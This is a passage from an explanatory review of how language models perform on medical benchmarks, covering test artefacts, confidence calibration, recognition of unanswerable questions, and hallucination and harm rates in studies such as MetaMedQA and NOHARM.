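Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) removed real medical knowledge from the test by inventing an organ, the Glianorex. They used language models to write textbooks and multiple-choice questions about it in English and French. The models they tested had no access to the textbooks, so they had no facts about the organ to recall. PromptLayer's *Can AI Fake Medical Knowledge?* (2024), a software company's summary of the study's first version, gives the models' average score as 67%.

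In an invented example, a patient's Glianorex, a fictional organ, makes too much of a hormone, and only one of the four treatments listed would lower a hormone level. A model could choose that treatment without having heard of the organ. Some of this is legitimate medical reasoning, since a doctor uses the same logic with an unfamiliar disease. Language models also wrote the questions, and other language models may find their style of right answer easy to spot. The models' scores on these questions are good evidence that a multiple-choice score can be high without any knowledge of the subject, but they do not show how much of a MedQA score comes from answering this way.

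Researchers found something similar with medical images in a set of stress tests published as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They asked models to answer quiz questions from two medical journals with and without the accompanying image, such as a scan or a photograph. On the *JAMA* questions, GPT-5 scored 86.6% with the image and 82.9% without. Clinicians who reviewed these questions thought that most could be answered from the text, so the small difference is not very surprising. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% without the image.

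The researchers then selected questions that should be impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 still got 37.7% of these right from the text alone, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options. GPT-4o got only 3.4% because it usually declined to answer, which was the sensible response. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) treats such findings as a sign that models rely more on recognising patterns than on robust reasoning.

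In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the wrong options with other plausible ones and left the correct option in place. With all four replaced, GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20%, which is chance level for five options. If the model had remembered the answers, it could still have picked them, so it more likely gained the extra points by using the original wrong options to narrow down the choice. Overlap checks would not detect this test-taking skill.

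Changing the order of the options lowered GPT-5's score by almost six points when the image was left out and raised it by almost five when the image was included. When the researchers replaced the image with one that made a wrong option correct, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. The rest of the question stayed the same and may have fitted the new image less well, which could have misled a doctor too.

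### Questions written to mislead

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 questions in which a familiar clue points to the wrong answer. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which exam questions often link to bleeding in the brain, but this patient has no brain. GPT-4o still considered a brain bleed possible. In another, which involves an amputated limb, o1 asserted that special cuffs can measure blood pressure on the forehead, though no such cuffs exist.

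Five physicians averaged 66% on these questions. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 with 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 50%, and o1 with 48%. Medical models that had done moderately well on ordinary exam questions scored close to zero. The questions required only basic knowledge, since at least two of three physicians had to agree that a new medical graduate could reasonably answer each one. The models' errors therefore look like failures to apply knowledge they had.

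The researchers designed the questions to exploit a weakness of language models, so 52% is not an estimate of how often models fail in general. On 20 of the 100 questions, most of the physicians also answered incorrectly, and DeepSeek-R1 reliably got nine of those 20 right. Several of the researchers later worked on Prem and colleagues' test, in which models wrote the questions and models scored slightly higher than the doctors. Whether models or doctors do better can evidently depend on who writes the questions and why.

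### Whether the altered tests are fair

Without a human comparison, a drop in a model's score is hard to interpret. Neither Bedi and colleagues nor Cocchieri and colleagues tested doctors on their altered questions. A doctor would barely notice Roman numerals, but might well lose points when the best treatment disappears from the list, or when asked for three wrong answers under time pressure. Llama 3.3's drop of 38 points is probably larger than a doctor's would be, but it is much harder to say whether DeepSeek-R1's drop of 9 points is.

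*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (2026), a review, points out that robustness tests can diverge from clinical reality, for example because their data do not always match routine clinical data in structure and completeness. A model that fails on an odd format may therefore still do well in a clinic. But the original multiple-choice format is no closer to clinical work, so a high score on it deserves the same scepticism.

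Many of these tests also used models that were soon out of date. The most recent evidence is for the drop in scores when options are removed, which Nananukul and Kejriwal found in every model they tested in September 2026. The "none of the other answers" effect persisted in GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but these were small or fast models with limited time to reason. The image tests included GPT-5, a flagship model of 2025. The newest models tested on the misleading questions were o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Newer reasoning models may do much better on them, since DeepSeek-R1's score fell much less than GPT-4o's when the right answer was taken out of the options.

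### Faulty questions in MedQA

Some of the questions that models get "wrong" have no good answer. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, gave OpenAI's o1 all 1,273 MedQA questions and compared its wrong answers with the source material. They attributed 41% of the initial errors to the benchmark: 22% involved questions that referred to a figure missing from the dataset, and 19% involved ambiguous questions.

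The remaining 37 errors were o1's own. This implies about 63 errors in total, including 14 from missing figures and 12 from ambiguity. o1's raw score would then be about 95%, or 97% without the 26 faulty questions. These 26 make up 2% of the test, but the true share of faulty questions is probably higher because the researchers looked only at questions o1 got wrong.

The top models of 2026 score between about 94% and 97% on MedQA, so faults in the test now affect scores by about as much as the models differ from one another. When a question is ambiguous or its answer key is wrong, a model that knows the medicine may lose the point, while one that has seen the question and its official answer will get it. A perfect score would therefore be a sign that a model had seen the test.

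Nananukul and Kejriwal used agreement among models to look for errors in the answer keys. Of the 3,076 questions in their four sets, 107 were missed by all twelve models in the main comparison. They flagged those on which at least eight models chose the same option. Such agreement may mean that the key is wrong or that the models learned the same error from similar training text, so a clinician still has to check each question. All twelve models answered 47% of the questions correctly, so almost half no longer distinguish weak models from strong ones.

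Liu and colleagues sorted o1's 37 genuine errors into four types: failing to combine information, choosing the wrong treatment, faulty diagnostic reasoning, and getting a basic principle wrong. They applied the same scheme to GPT-4.5, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and each model had a different mix of errors. Only the last type is clearly a lack of knowledge, since the others can occur in a model that has all the relevant facts.

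The researchers also tried to improve reasoning directly, using a **sparse autoencoder**. This is a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity h as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

h ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how strongly it is active, and b is a constant. The researchers looked for features specific to reasoning and strengthened them while the model worked, in effect replacing h with h + αd for some positive α. Doing this requires access to a model's internal activity, which OpenAI does not provide for o1.

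Strengthening these features significantly improved accuracy on MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. Steering adds no medical facts, so the gain must have come from better use of information already in the model, much as majority voting raised Flan-PaLM's score. The gain is also hard to reconcile with the idea that exam scores mostly reflect remembered answers, since reasoning helps little when a model can recall the answer. But the steered model also reasoned at greater length, and the extra length alone may explain the improvement.

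## Whether a model can tell when it is wrong

Tests with altered exam questions suggest that a model knows some answers firmly and others hardly at all. A doctor cannot tell from a single fluent answer which kind it is, unless it comes with a reliable confidence score. The 2023 Google study included a first experiment on such scores, and later researchers have tested them more thoroughly.

### Calibration and discrimination

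A model is calibrated if, at every confidence level, its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

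A model can be well calibrated without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and vice versa. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to each of 100 answers and gets 80 of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, and its confidence scores don't help a doctor choose which answers to check. A second model also gets 80 right, with 99% confidence in each of those and 90% in each of the 20 wrong ones. It is badly overconfident in its wrong answers, but its AUROC is 1. A doctor who learned to check every answer below 95% would catch every error.

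The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's n answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. For each bin Bₘ they take the gap between the share of right answers and the average confidence, and then average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It gives 95% confidence to 800 answers, of which 608 (76%) are right, and 60% confidence to the other 200, of which 100 (50%) are right. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.19 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.172, so the model's confidence is about 17 points too high on average. The model's confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones poorly, which the ECE does not measure. The AUROC is about 0.60 because 192 of the 292 wrong answers carry the higher confidence.

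### Three ways to get a confidence score

The simplest method is to ask the model for the probability that its answer is right, either along with the question or in a second prompt that includes the answer. This works with any chatbot. However, the model generates this number in the same way as the rest of its text, so it may not reflect the actual chance that the answer is right.

Researchers can also read the **token probabilities**. Before a model writes the letter of its answer, the network gives each possible letter k a score ℓₖ, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

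pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

Estimating a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to words takes only one run, but makers of commercial models don't always provide those probabilities. The method is also harder to use with free text, where the probability of each word depends on phrasing as well as on medical content.

The third method measures **agreement among samples**, using the same vote counting that raised Flan-PaLM's exam score. In the invented Parkinson's example, the votes split 6, 4 and 1, so the confidence in amantadine is 55%. Some researchers instead use the entropy of the votes, H = −Σ p log p, which is 0 when all samples agree and higher when there is more doubt. In this example it is about 0.92. This method requires running the model many times, and with free text somebody has to decide which answers mean the same thing.

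An early comparison of the three methods, in 2024, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Physicians marked the models' free-text answers to questions about diagnosis and treatment. When asked directly, the models consistently overestimated how often they were right. Agreement between a model's answers generally separated right answers from wrong ones best, but the results depended on how the researchers measured it. Comparing the meaning of the answers numerically gave the best discrimination, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.79, but poor calibration. Having GPT-4 count the matching answers gave slightly lower AUROCs, 0.66 to 0.74, but much better calibration.

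Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, considered that comparison too narrow and its models outdated. They tested ten open models on 1,810 questions from eleven specialties. Agreement among ten sampled answers, measured by entropy, again did best. This method worked for nearly all the models, including one with only 3 billion parameters. Most of the methods that needed less computation did badly on calibration and discrimination, though larger models gave better confidence scores when asked. Extra medical training did not reliably help. Reliability also varied between specialties and types of question, so a good average may not hold in a particular clinic.

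### The 2023 withholding experiment

The Google researchers tested **selective prediction**, in which a system withholds an answer when its confidence is low. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* describes how they had Flan-PaLM write 41 chains of thought for each MedQA question, instead of the 11 used for its score of 67.6%. They measured confidence by how many chains gave the same answer, then raised the number required for the system to answer. Accuracy on the questions it still answered rose as it withheld more, and reached 82.5% when it withheld the least consistent 45%.

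MedQA's test set has 1,273 questions, so the system answered about 700 and got about 122 of those wrong. If its accuracy on the whole test was still about 67.6%, its preferred answers to the questions it declined were right about 49% of the time. In that case, withholding those answers avoided roughly 290 errors but also lost roughly 280 correct answers, and the errors it still made were about 30% of the total.

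The experiment is good evidence of discrimination, since answers with more votes were more often right. It did not test calibration, which would mean checking whether answers with, say, 30 of 41 votes (73%) were right 73% of the time. So a hospital that wanted no more than one error in 20 answers could not set a cut-off from the vote share alone. It would have to test the system on its own questions, and might find that no cut-off met the target.

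The experiment also provides little evidence about open questions. On an exam, a computer can count how often the model chooses each letter. Written answers are harder to compare, because two answers about ear pain may give the same advice in different words, or name the same cause but differ on whether to see a doctor. The researchers did not extend the method to the written answers that clinicians rated, which are the kind patients would need it for.

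Agreement between samples also cannot catch a mistake that the model makes every time. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and reports an extreme case. Qwen3-VL-32B's samples always agreed on the closed questions, so its measured confidence was 100% throughout, but only 80.3% of its answers were right. Its AUROC was therefore 0.5, the same as chance.

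The Google researchers called their analysis preliminary and wrote that LLMs "seem to encode uncertainty about their knowledge in the medical domain". That is a fair reading of their results, which came from one model on one exam.

### When models state their own confidence

Sampling 41 answers is impractical in a chat, so later studies mostly asked models how confident they were. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, 2025) tested twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 655 questions from official specialty exams and two GPT-4 rewordings of each, for a total of 1,965 questions. The models answered each question and divided 100 percentage points of confidence among its four options.

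Mean confidence barely differed between right and wrong answers. The study reports a gap of 0.6 to 5.4 points, although its table shows 5.9 points for Llama 3 70B. Four of the weaker models were more confident on average when wrong. Weaker models also tended to be more confident overall. Qwen2-7B was right 46% of the time with a mean confidence of 76%, while GPT-4o was right 74% of the time with a mean confidence of 63%.

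A difference in means is a crude measure of discrimination because it ignores how widely the scores spread. GPT-4o's scores had a standard deviation of about 15 points. If they followed a bell curve, its gap of 5.4 points would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.60, which is better than chance but too low for a doctor to use the scores to decide which answers to check.

Newer models are better calibrated. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 questions from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Each model answered a question, then rated its certainty from 0 to 100 in a second prompt.

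| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6 | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6 | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4 | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7 | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but ranked fifth on calibration because it was overconfident. The models' average expected calibration error ranged from 0.041 on questions about skin to 0.141 on social and preventive medicine. Boie and colleagues did not control for difficulty, so this difference may come from how hard the questions were rather than from the specialties.

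These figures probably make the best models look slightly worse calibrated than they are. With only 100 answers per specialty, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.02 to 0.04, because random gaps in either direction add to the score. The skin result could therefore be close to ideal. ECE also doesn't measure discrimination, so the table doesn't show whether Claude Sonnet 4.5's confidence drops on the answers it gets wrong.

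How researchers ask for confidence affects the result. GPT-4o was underconfident by about 11 points when it had to divide its confidence among four options. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) asked it for one confidence score with each answer to 500 MedMCQA questions and found it overconfident. GPT-5 was slightly underconfident in the same test. The questions differed too, but confidence scores that vary this much between studies are hard to use as probabilities.

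In the most recent test, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, ran GPT-6 Sol on MetaMedQA, a modified version of MedQA, in September 2026. The model gave 93.2% of its answers a confidence of at least 90%, and 85.9% of those were right. It was this confident in 180 of its 237 errors. Answers with a confidence between 80% and 90% were right only 41.1% of the time, so even this slightly lower confidence meant that an answer was probably wrong.

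Even so, the confidence scores ranked the answers well. The AUROC was 0.801, and the 52.8% of answers with the highest scores were right 94.2% of the time, compared with 82.7% for all answers. That is a much larger reduction in errors than Flan-PaLM achieved by withholding a similar share of answers, though the question sets differ. A hospital could use such a model if it set the confidence cut-off by testing and did not treat a stated confidence of 90% as a 90% chance of being right.

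### Questions with no right answer

All these tests measure whether a model can identify which of its exam answers are right. A doctor also has to notice when none of the available answers fits, or when the question makes no sense. *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) introduced MetaMedQA to test this kind of metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking.

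MetaMedQA has 1,373 questions, each with four ordinary options plus "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". An ordinary option is correct for 1,096 of them, "None of the above" for 115, and "I don't know" for the remaining 162. Of those 162, 100 concern the Glianorex, the invented organ from Griot's earlier work, and the other 62 are malformed, for instance because they refer to a missing image. Griot and colleagues tested twelve models and found that all of them failed to recognise the limits of their knowledge and gave confident answers even when the correct option was missing.

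*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), a reply to this work, argues that metacognition consists of several abilities and that a model can have some without the others. It reports MetaMedQA results for GPT-5.5 and for GPT-4.1 nano, a small model. The table also includes results from Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho for GPT-6 Sol and Jev, a new kind of model that only assigns probabilities to the options it receives instead of writing text.

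| | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Sol | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 56.4 | 84.9 | 82.7 | 74.8 |
| ECE | 0.276 | 0.062 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| AUROC | 0.582 | 0.819 | 0.801 | 0.845 |
| Chose "None of the above" when correct (%) | 19.1 | 67.8 | 73.9 | 53.9 |
| Chose "I don't know" when correct (%) | 25.9 | 56.2 | 8.6 | 10.5 |

The figures support the reply. Of the models in the table, GPT-6 Sol was the most likely to choose "None of the above" when that was correct and the least likely to choose "I don't know". Jev had the best discrimination and was almost as well calibrated as GPT-5.5, but it rarely chose "I don't know". GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-4.1 nano on every measure, but it still missed a third of the questions whose correct answer was "None of the above" and almost half of the unanswerable ones, and its average confidence in wrong answers was still high.

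GPT-6 Sol is newer than GPT-5.5 but chose "I don't know" less than a sixth as often when that was the correct answer. The instructions may explain more of this gap than the models do. In the GPT-5.5 study, the model was asked with each question whether it needed more information, which may have hinted that some questions lacked it. GPT-6 Sol had no such hint. According to Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, Griot's team found that GPT-4o chose "I don't know" on only 3.7% of the unanswerable questions with the basic prompt, but on 44.4% to 51.8% when the prompt warned that some questions might be unanswerable.

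An exam candidate who loses nothing by guessing would also rarely choose "I don't know". A model's low score on these questions may therefore come from a habit of guessing in exams as much as from an inability to recognise nonsense. But patients and doctors don't warn a chatbot that their question may be unanswerable, so its behaviour without a warning is what matters to them. A developer could include the warning in the instructions that start every conversation. The warning might also make the model decline questions it would have answered correctly, which would need testing.

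*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) offers a different reply. Nazzal wrote 45 vignettes in which an older patient has either probable Alzheimer's disease or memory trouble caused by depression, and varied how strongly the evidence favored one diagnosis. Some vignettes had conflicting signs or missing information. Nazzal gave GPT-4.1 nano each vignette in three formats. The model's confidence rose with the strength of the evidence and fell when information was missing, and its AUROC was 0.876.

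That AUROC is based on only seven wrong answers, five of them from one group of nine trials in which the evidence moderately favoured Alzheimer's but included signs of depression. The model was right in four of those nine trials, with an average confidence of 73%. Its confidence was least reliable in these mixed cases, where a doctor would most want a second opinion.

The same model, GPT-4.1 nano, did far worse on MetaMedQA, where its AUROC was 0.582. Its average confidence was nearly the same on both tests, 78.4% on the vignettes and 79.7% on MetaMedQA, but it was right 93.5% of the time on the first and 56.4% on the second. It was therefore underconfident on the easy cases and badly overconfident on the hard questions. A good result on one set of cases is weak evidence of how the model will do on another.

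### The humility deficit

In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem gets worse as models grow. They tested 17 models on MedQA, MedMCQA and difficult real cases from *JAMA*. They measured how often each model chose the correct answer, then how often it chose "None of the above" when that option replaced the correct answer. They call the first rate minus the second the **humility deficit**.

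Every model did much worse when the correct answer was missing. With three wrong options and "None of the above", GPT-4o rejected the wrong options in about 30% of the *JAMA* cases and GPT-5.2 in about 50%. The largest Qwen 2.5 model, with 72 billion parameters, did so less often than guessing would. Within the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, larger models generally had a larger deficit.

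The wording of the safe option also mattered. GPT-5.2's rate on the *JAMA* cases fell from about 50% to 25% when the option read "I don't know", and to 20% when it read "I need assistance". When both "None of the above" and "I don't know" were available, it chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time. Guo and colleagues suspect the cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and may reward answering over refusing. They did not test this.

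A growing deficit does not necessarily mean that larger models are less cautious. Suppose a small model is right 40% of the time and rejects wrong options 20% of the time, while a large one is right 90% of the time and rejects wrong options 50% of the time. The deficit doubles from 20 to 40 points, even though the large model rejects wrong options more than twice as often. On the *JAMA* cases, GPT-5.2 rejected wrong options more often than the older GPT-4o.

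As in the "none of the other answers" study, some of the "wrong" answers may also have been reasonable, especially on the *JAMA* cases, which ask what the doctor should do next. Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which is not quite true, since the question itself still contained all the information. These tests show that models seldom reject all the clinical answers they are offered, but they are weaker evidence that models cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

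### Correcting the confidence afterwards

Poor calibration is fairly easy to repair when researchers can read the token scores. In **temperature scaling**, they divide every score by one number T before turning the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(ℓₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/T)

If four options have scores of 6, 2, 0 and 0, the top option has a probability of 98%. Dividing the scores by T = 4 lowers this to 55%. The same option stays on top, so accuracy does not change. The researchers choose the T that fits best on questions with known answers, then apply it to new ones.

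*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) measured how well the confidence of two 7-billion-parameter models matched their accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B answered 56.1% of the English questions, taken from MedMCQA, correctly. It gave a probability above 99% to 68.9% of its answers, but only 65.6% of those were right. Temperature scaling with T = 8.7 cut its expected calibration error from 0.388 to 0.068. Across both models and both languages, scaling removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error.

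Scaling cannot make a model's confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. After scaling, Jais, a model adapted for Arabic, had a low ECE of 0.042 on the Arabic questions, but it gave nearly every answer a confidence of about 27% to 35%. It was right 30.8% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.579. From these scores, a doctor could correctly conclude that any given answer was probably wrong, but could hardly tell which answers were right. Qwen's confidence was more useful. When it answered only the 20% of English questions on which it was most confident, its error rate fell from 43.9% to 9.8%.

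**Conformal prediction** replaces the single answer with a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works as follows:

1. Take m questions with known answers and compute s = 1 − p for each, where p is the probability the model gave to the right option.
2. Sort these values and take the one at position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold q. Here α is the error rate to be allowed. With 999 questions and α = 0.10, q is the 900th smallest value.
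3. For a new question, include every option whose 1 − p is no larger than q.

If q is 0.85, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 15%. With the vote shares from the Parkinson's example as probabilities, the set would contain amantadine and levodopa but not ribavirin. A doctor would then know that the model was uncertain between two drugs.

The method came within 0.6 percentage points of its target in all 24 of Mariya's settings, but the sets of answer options it produced were often too large to help. At the 90% level, Qwen's sets on English questions averaged 2.5 of the four options, and a quarter of them contained all four. The sets shrink only if the model becomes better at distinguishing between the options.

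The 90% figure is also an average over all questions, so the rate in a single specialty can be lower. It holds only if new questions resemble those used to set the threshold and the right answer is among the options. The method therefore gives no guarantee for MetaMedQA's malformed questions, or when a patient's illness is not among the options.

### How people compare

People's confidence is unreliable too. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* compared people with several chatbots on general factual questions whose answers nobody could look up. People were overconfident, and every chatbot except ChatGPT was better calibrated. However, individual people were better than every model except Gemini at judging which of their own answers were right. None of the results was far from chance. The questions were not about patients, so the results may be a poor guide to how well a doctor judges a diagnosis.

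PubMedQA includes "maybe" as an answer for abstracts whose evidence is inconclusive. In the tests by Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, GPT-6 Sol answered "maybe" for only 25.5% of these abstracts, and Jev for 27.3%. Jev's overall accuracy was 78.4%, close to a single human annotator's 78.0%. But on macro-F1, a score that gives "maybe" the same weight as "yes" and "no", the annotator scored 0.722 and Jev 0.654. The annotator was most likely better at recognising inconclusive evidence.

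## How often models give false, incomplete or harmful medical advice

Even a well-calibrated model gives some wrong answers, and patients need to know how common and how dangerous they are. Published estimates of how often models hallucinate in medical tasks range from under 2% to 83%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers designed the tests.

### Why published rates differ so much

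Researchers use "hallucination" for several kinds of error. The most obvious is an invented fact, such as Med-PaLM's citations of studies that did not exist. Another is an unsupported inference, a conclusion that true facts do not justify. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, give an example from ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health tool for the public. In the case of a man with an asthma attack, its response mentioned his raised carbon dioxide, an early sign that he was not breathing well enough. But it recommended that he see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, partly because he could still speak in full sentences.

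In the same study, ChatGPT Health made a clear error of omission. A 27-year-old man wrote that he had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health always showed him a banner with a crisis line when his message left out his normal blood test results, but never when it included them. Many tests of hallucination would miss this error.

Rates also depend on the task. A model that summarises a consultation is given the facts. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) studied such summaries, and Respan (2026), a software company, reports its rates as 1.47% for hallucinations and 3.45% for omissions. These are shares of sentences, so if each sentence had a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, a 30-sentence note would contain at least one about 36% of the time. Respan adds that 44% of the hallucinations were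 major, and that they clustered in the section that sets out the patient's plan. On a benchmark of long patient conversations and dense case reports, which require the model to infer more, leading models hallucinated at rates between 29.1% and 59.0%.

Studies also differ in what they count as a bad answer and in who judges it. Med-PaLM's 18.7% rate of incorrect or inappropriate content includes unsuitable statements as well as false ones. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reports on a test in which raters judged a fifth of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek "highly problematic", a label that depends on their threshold.

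The highest rates come from tests that plant a falsehood in the question. Researchers at Mount Sinai put false details into simulated cases, and models repeated or elaborated on them at rates of up to 83%, according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025). A cautionary instruction in the prompt lowered the rates, but not to zero. These tests measure whether a model challenges its user, so 83% is a poor estimate of how often a model invents things when the question contains no false details. In practice, a doctor's mistaken note can mislead a model in the same way.

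### Missing facts and faulty reasoning

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) defines hallucination broadly, as any output that is false, illogical or unsupported by authoritative evidence in a way that could change a clinical decision. The researchers applied this definition to seven general-purpose models and four medical ones, which they tested on seven tasks covering medical reasoning and finding biomedical information.

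The median general-purpose model gave hallucination-free responses 76.6% of the time, and the median medical model 51.3%. The reported Mann-Whitney U of 27 implies that the general-purpose model did better in 27 of the 28 possible pairings, so the gap does not come from one or two outliers. The gap may be due to model size, however, because developers of medical models have often started from fairly small general ones. Cocchieri and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing MedGemma 4B with its own base model, and they found no gain in consistency from medical training.

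Asking models to reason step by step significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models, it raised the share of responses without hallucinations from 87.6% to more than 97%. The technique had not helped Flan-PaLM on exams, probably because Flan-PaLM reasoned less well than newer models.

Physicians attributed 64% to 72% of the remaining errors to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, not to gaps in knowledge. For example, a model might correctly state that carbamazepine makes the contraceptive pill less effective, yet name carbamazepine as the cause of a pregnancy that began before the woman started taking it.

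This finding supports the claim that models encode clinical knowledge, in the sense that they can recall it. If most errors come from reasoning, the model usually had the relevant facts and misapplied them. Liu and colleagues' analysis of o1's exam mistakes suggested the same. But the finding counts against any claim that the knowledge is reliable, because a patient receives the same bad advice whether the model lacks a fact or fails to use it. Giving the model more medical text or a search tool would do little to stop it from misapplying facts it already has.

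The percentage of errors attributed to reasoning should not carry too much weight. A physician who reads a wrong answer has to guess why the model went wrong, and what looks like a reasoning error may come from a missing fact about how two events are connected. The percentage is also a share of the remaining errors, so it will rise as models learn more facts, even if the number of reasoning failures stays the same.

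### NOHARM: potential harm on specialist consultations

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harm could follow if a doctor did exactly what a model recommended and nothing else. Counting hallucinations, by contrast, gives a trivial mistake the same weight as a fatal one. Wu and colleagues have since expanded the study, and the figures here come from the latest version (2026) unless stated otherwise.

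The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist replies without seeing the patient. The researchers chose 100 of the 4,356 consultations they had from 2023 and 2024, taking ten from each of ten specialties. They changed details such as ages and laboratory values to prevent patients from being identified, and filled in missing information. They also made ten variants of each case, 1,000 in total, with changes that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history.

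They scored the answers as follows:

1. Eight language models suggested good and bad actions for each case. A physician, with the help of language models, merged similar suggestions, which reduced 17,278 actions to 4,249.
2. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings. This produced 12,747 ratings.
3. A rating of 7 or more means that a doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A rating of 3 or less means that a doctor should not, so recommending it is an error of commission.
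4. The distance from the midpoint sets the severity. Ratings of 1 and 9 mark severe errors, 2 and 8 moderate ones, and 3 and 7 mild ones. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians agree that it is.
5. A language model compares each written answer with the list. A second model checks its work.

The automatic marks matched physicians' marks about as closely as physicians' marks matched one another (0.80 against 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Google's Gemini models did the marking, but OpenAI's models scored highest among the general-purpose models, including when Claude checked the results, so bias towards a developer's own models is unlikely to explain the ranking.

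#### Severe errors by model

The main analysis covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. These systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. AMBOSS says its clinical tool had the lowest rate. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) report in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* that GPT-5.5 was the best general-purpose model, with such errors in 8.9% of cases, and Llama 4 Maverick was the worst, with errors in almost one case in four.

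Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher share than for any model's advice. Inaction can only cause errors of omission, so 37% of cases had at least one action that all three physicians considered critical. If all of GPT-5.5's severe errors were omissions, it missed a critical action in about a quarter of those cases.

Across all the models, more than 80% of severe errors were omissions, and the share was larger in weaker models. Omissions are harder to catch than a wrong dose because an incomplete answer looks complete to a reader who doesn't know what is missing.

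One case involved both kinds of error. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to the cancer drug nivolumab, turning blue and developing unstable blood pressure. She wants to continue treatment, and her next dose is in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist, and the marker found no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro also called the reaction severe, but advised giving the dose as a slower infusion after drugs to dampen a new reaction. Its plan, as printed, also omitted a referral to an allergist. Since both models recognised the danger, the difference in their advice again points to a failure in applying knowledge.

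All the models did worse on the variants, although the added details should have made no difference. The clinical tools declined less than the general-purpose models and had the lowest error rates overall. This contradicts the *Nature Medicine* comparison, in which the general-purpose models did better. The two studies may have tested different tools, and NOHARM mainly rewards complete plans, while the doctors in the other study also rated clarity. Asking the general-purpose models for complete answers raised their scores, but they still scored below the clinical tools.

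The marker often treats an action as missing if the answer implies it without stating it, which raises the error rates. Many omissions concern counselling and follow-up, which a doctor may consider too obvious to write down, and counting these also raises the rates. The rule that three physicians must agree on a severe rating lowers them. Wu and colleagues describe the results as indicators for this set of cases, not as rates of real events.

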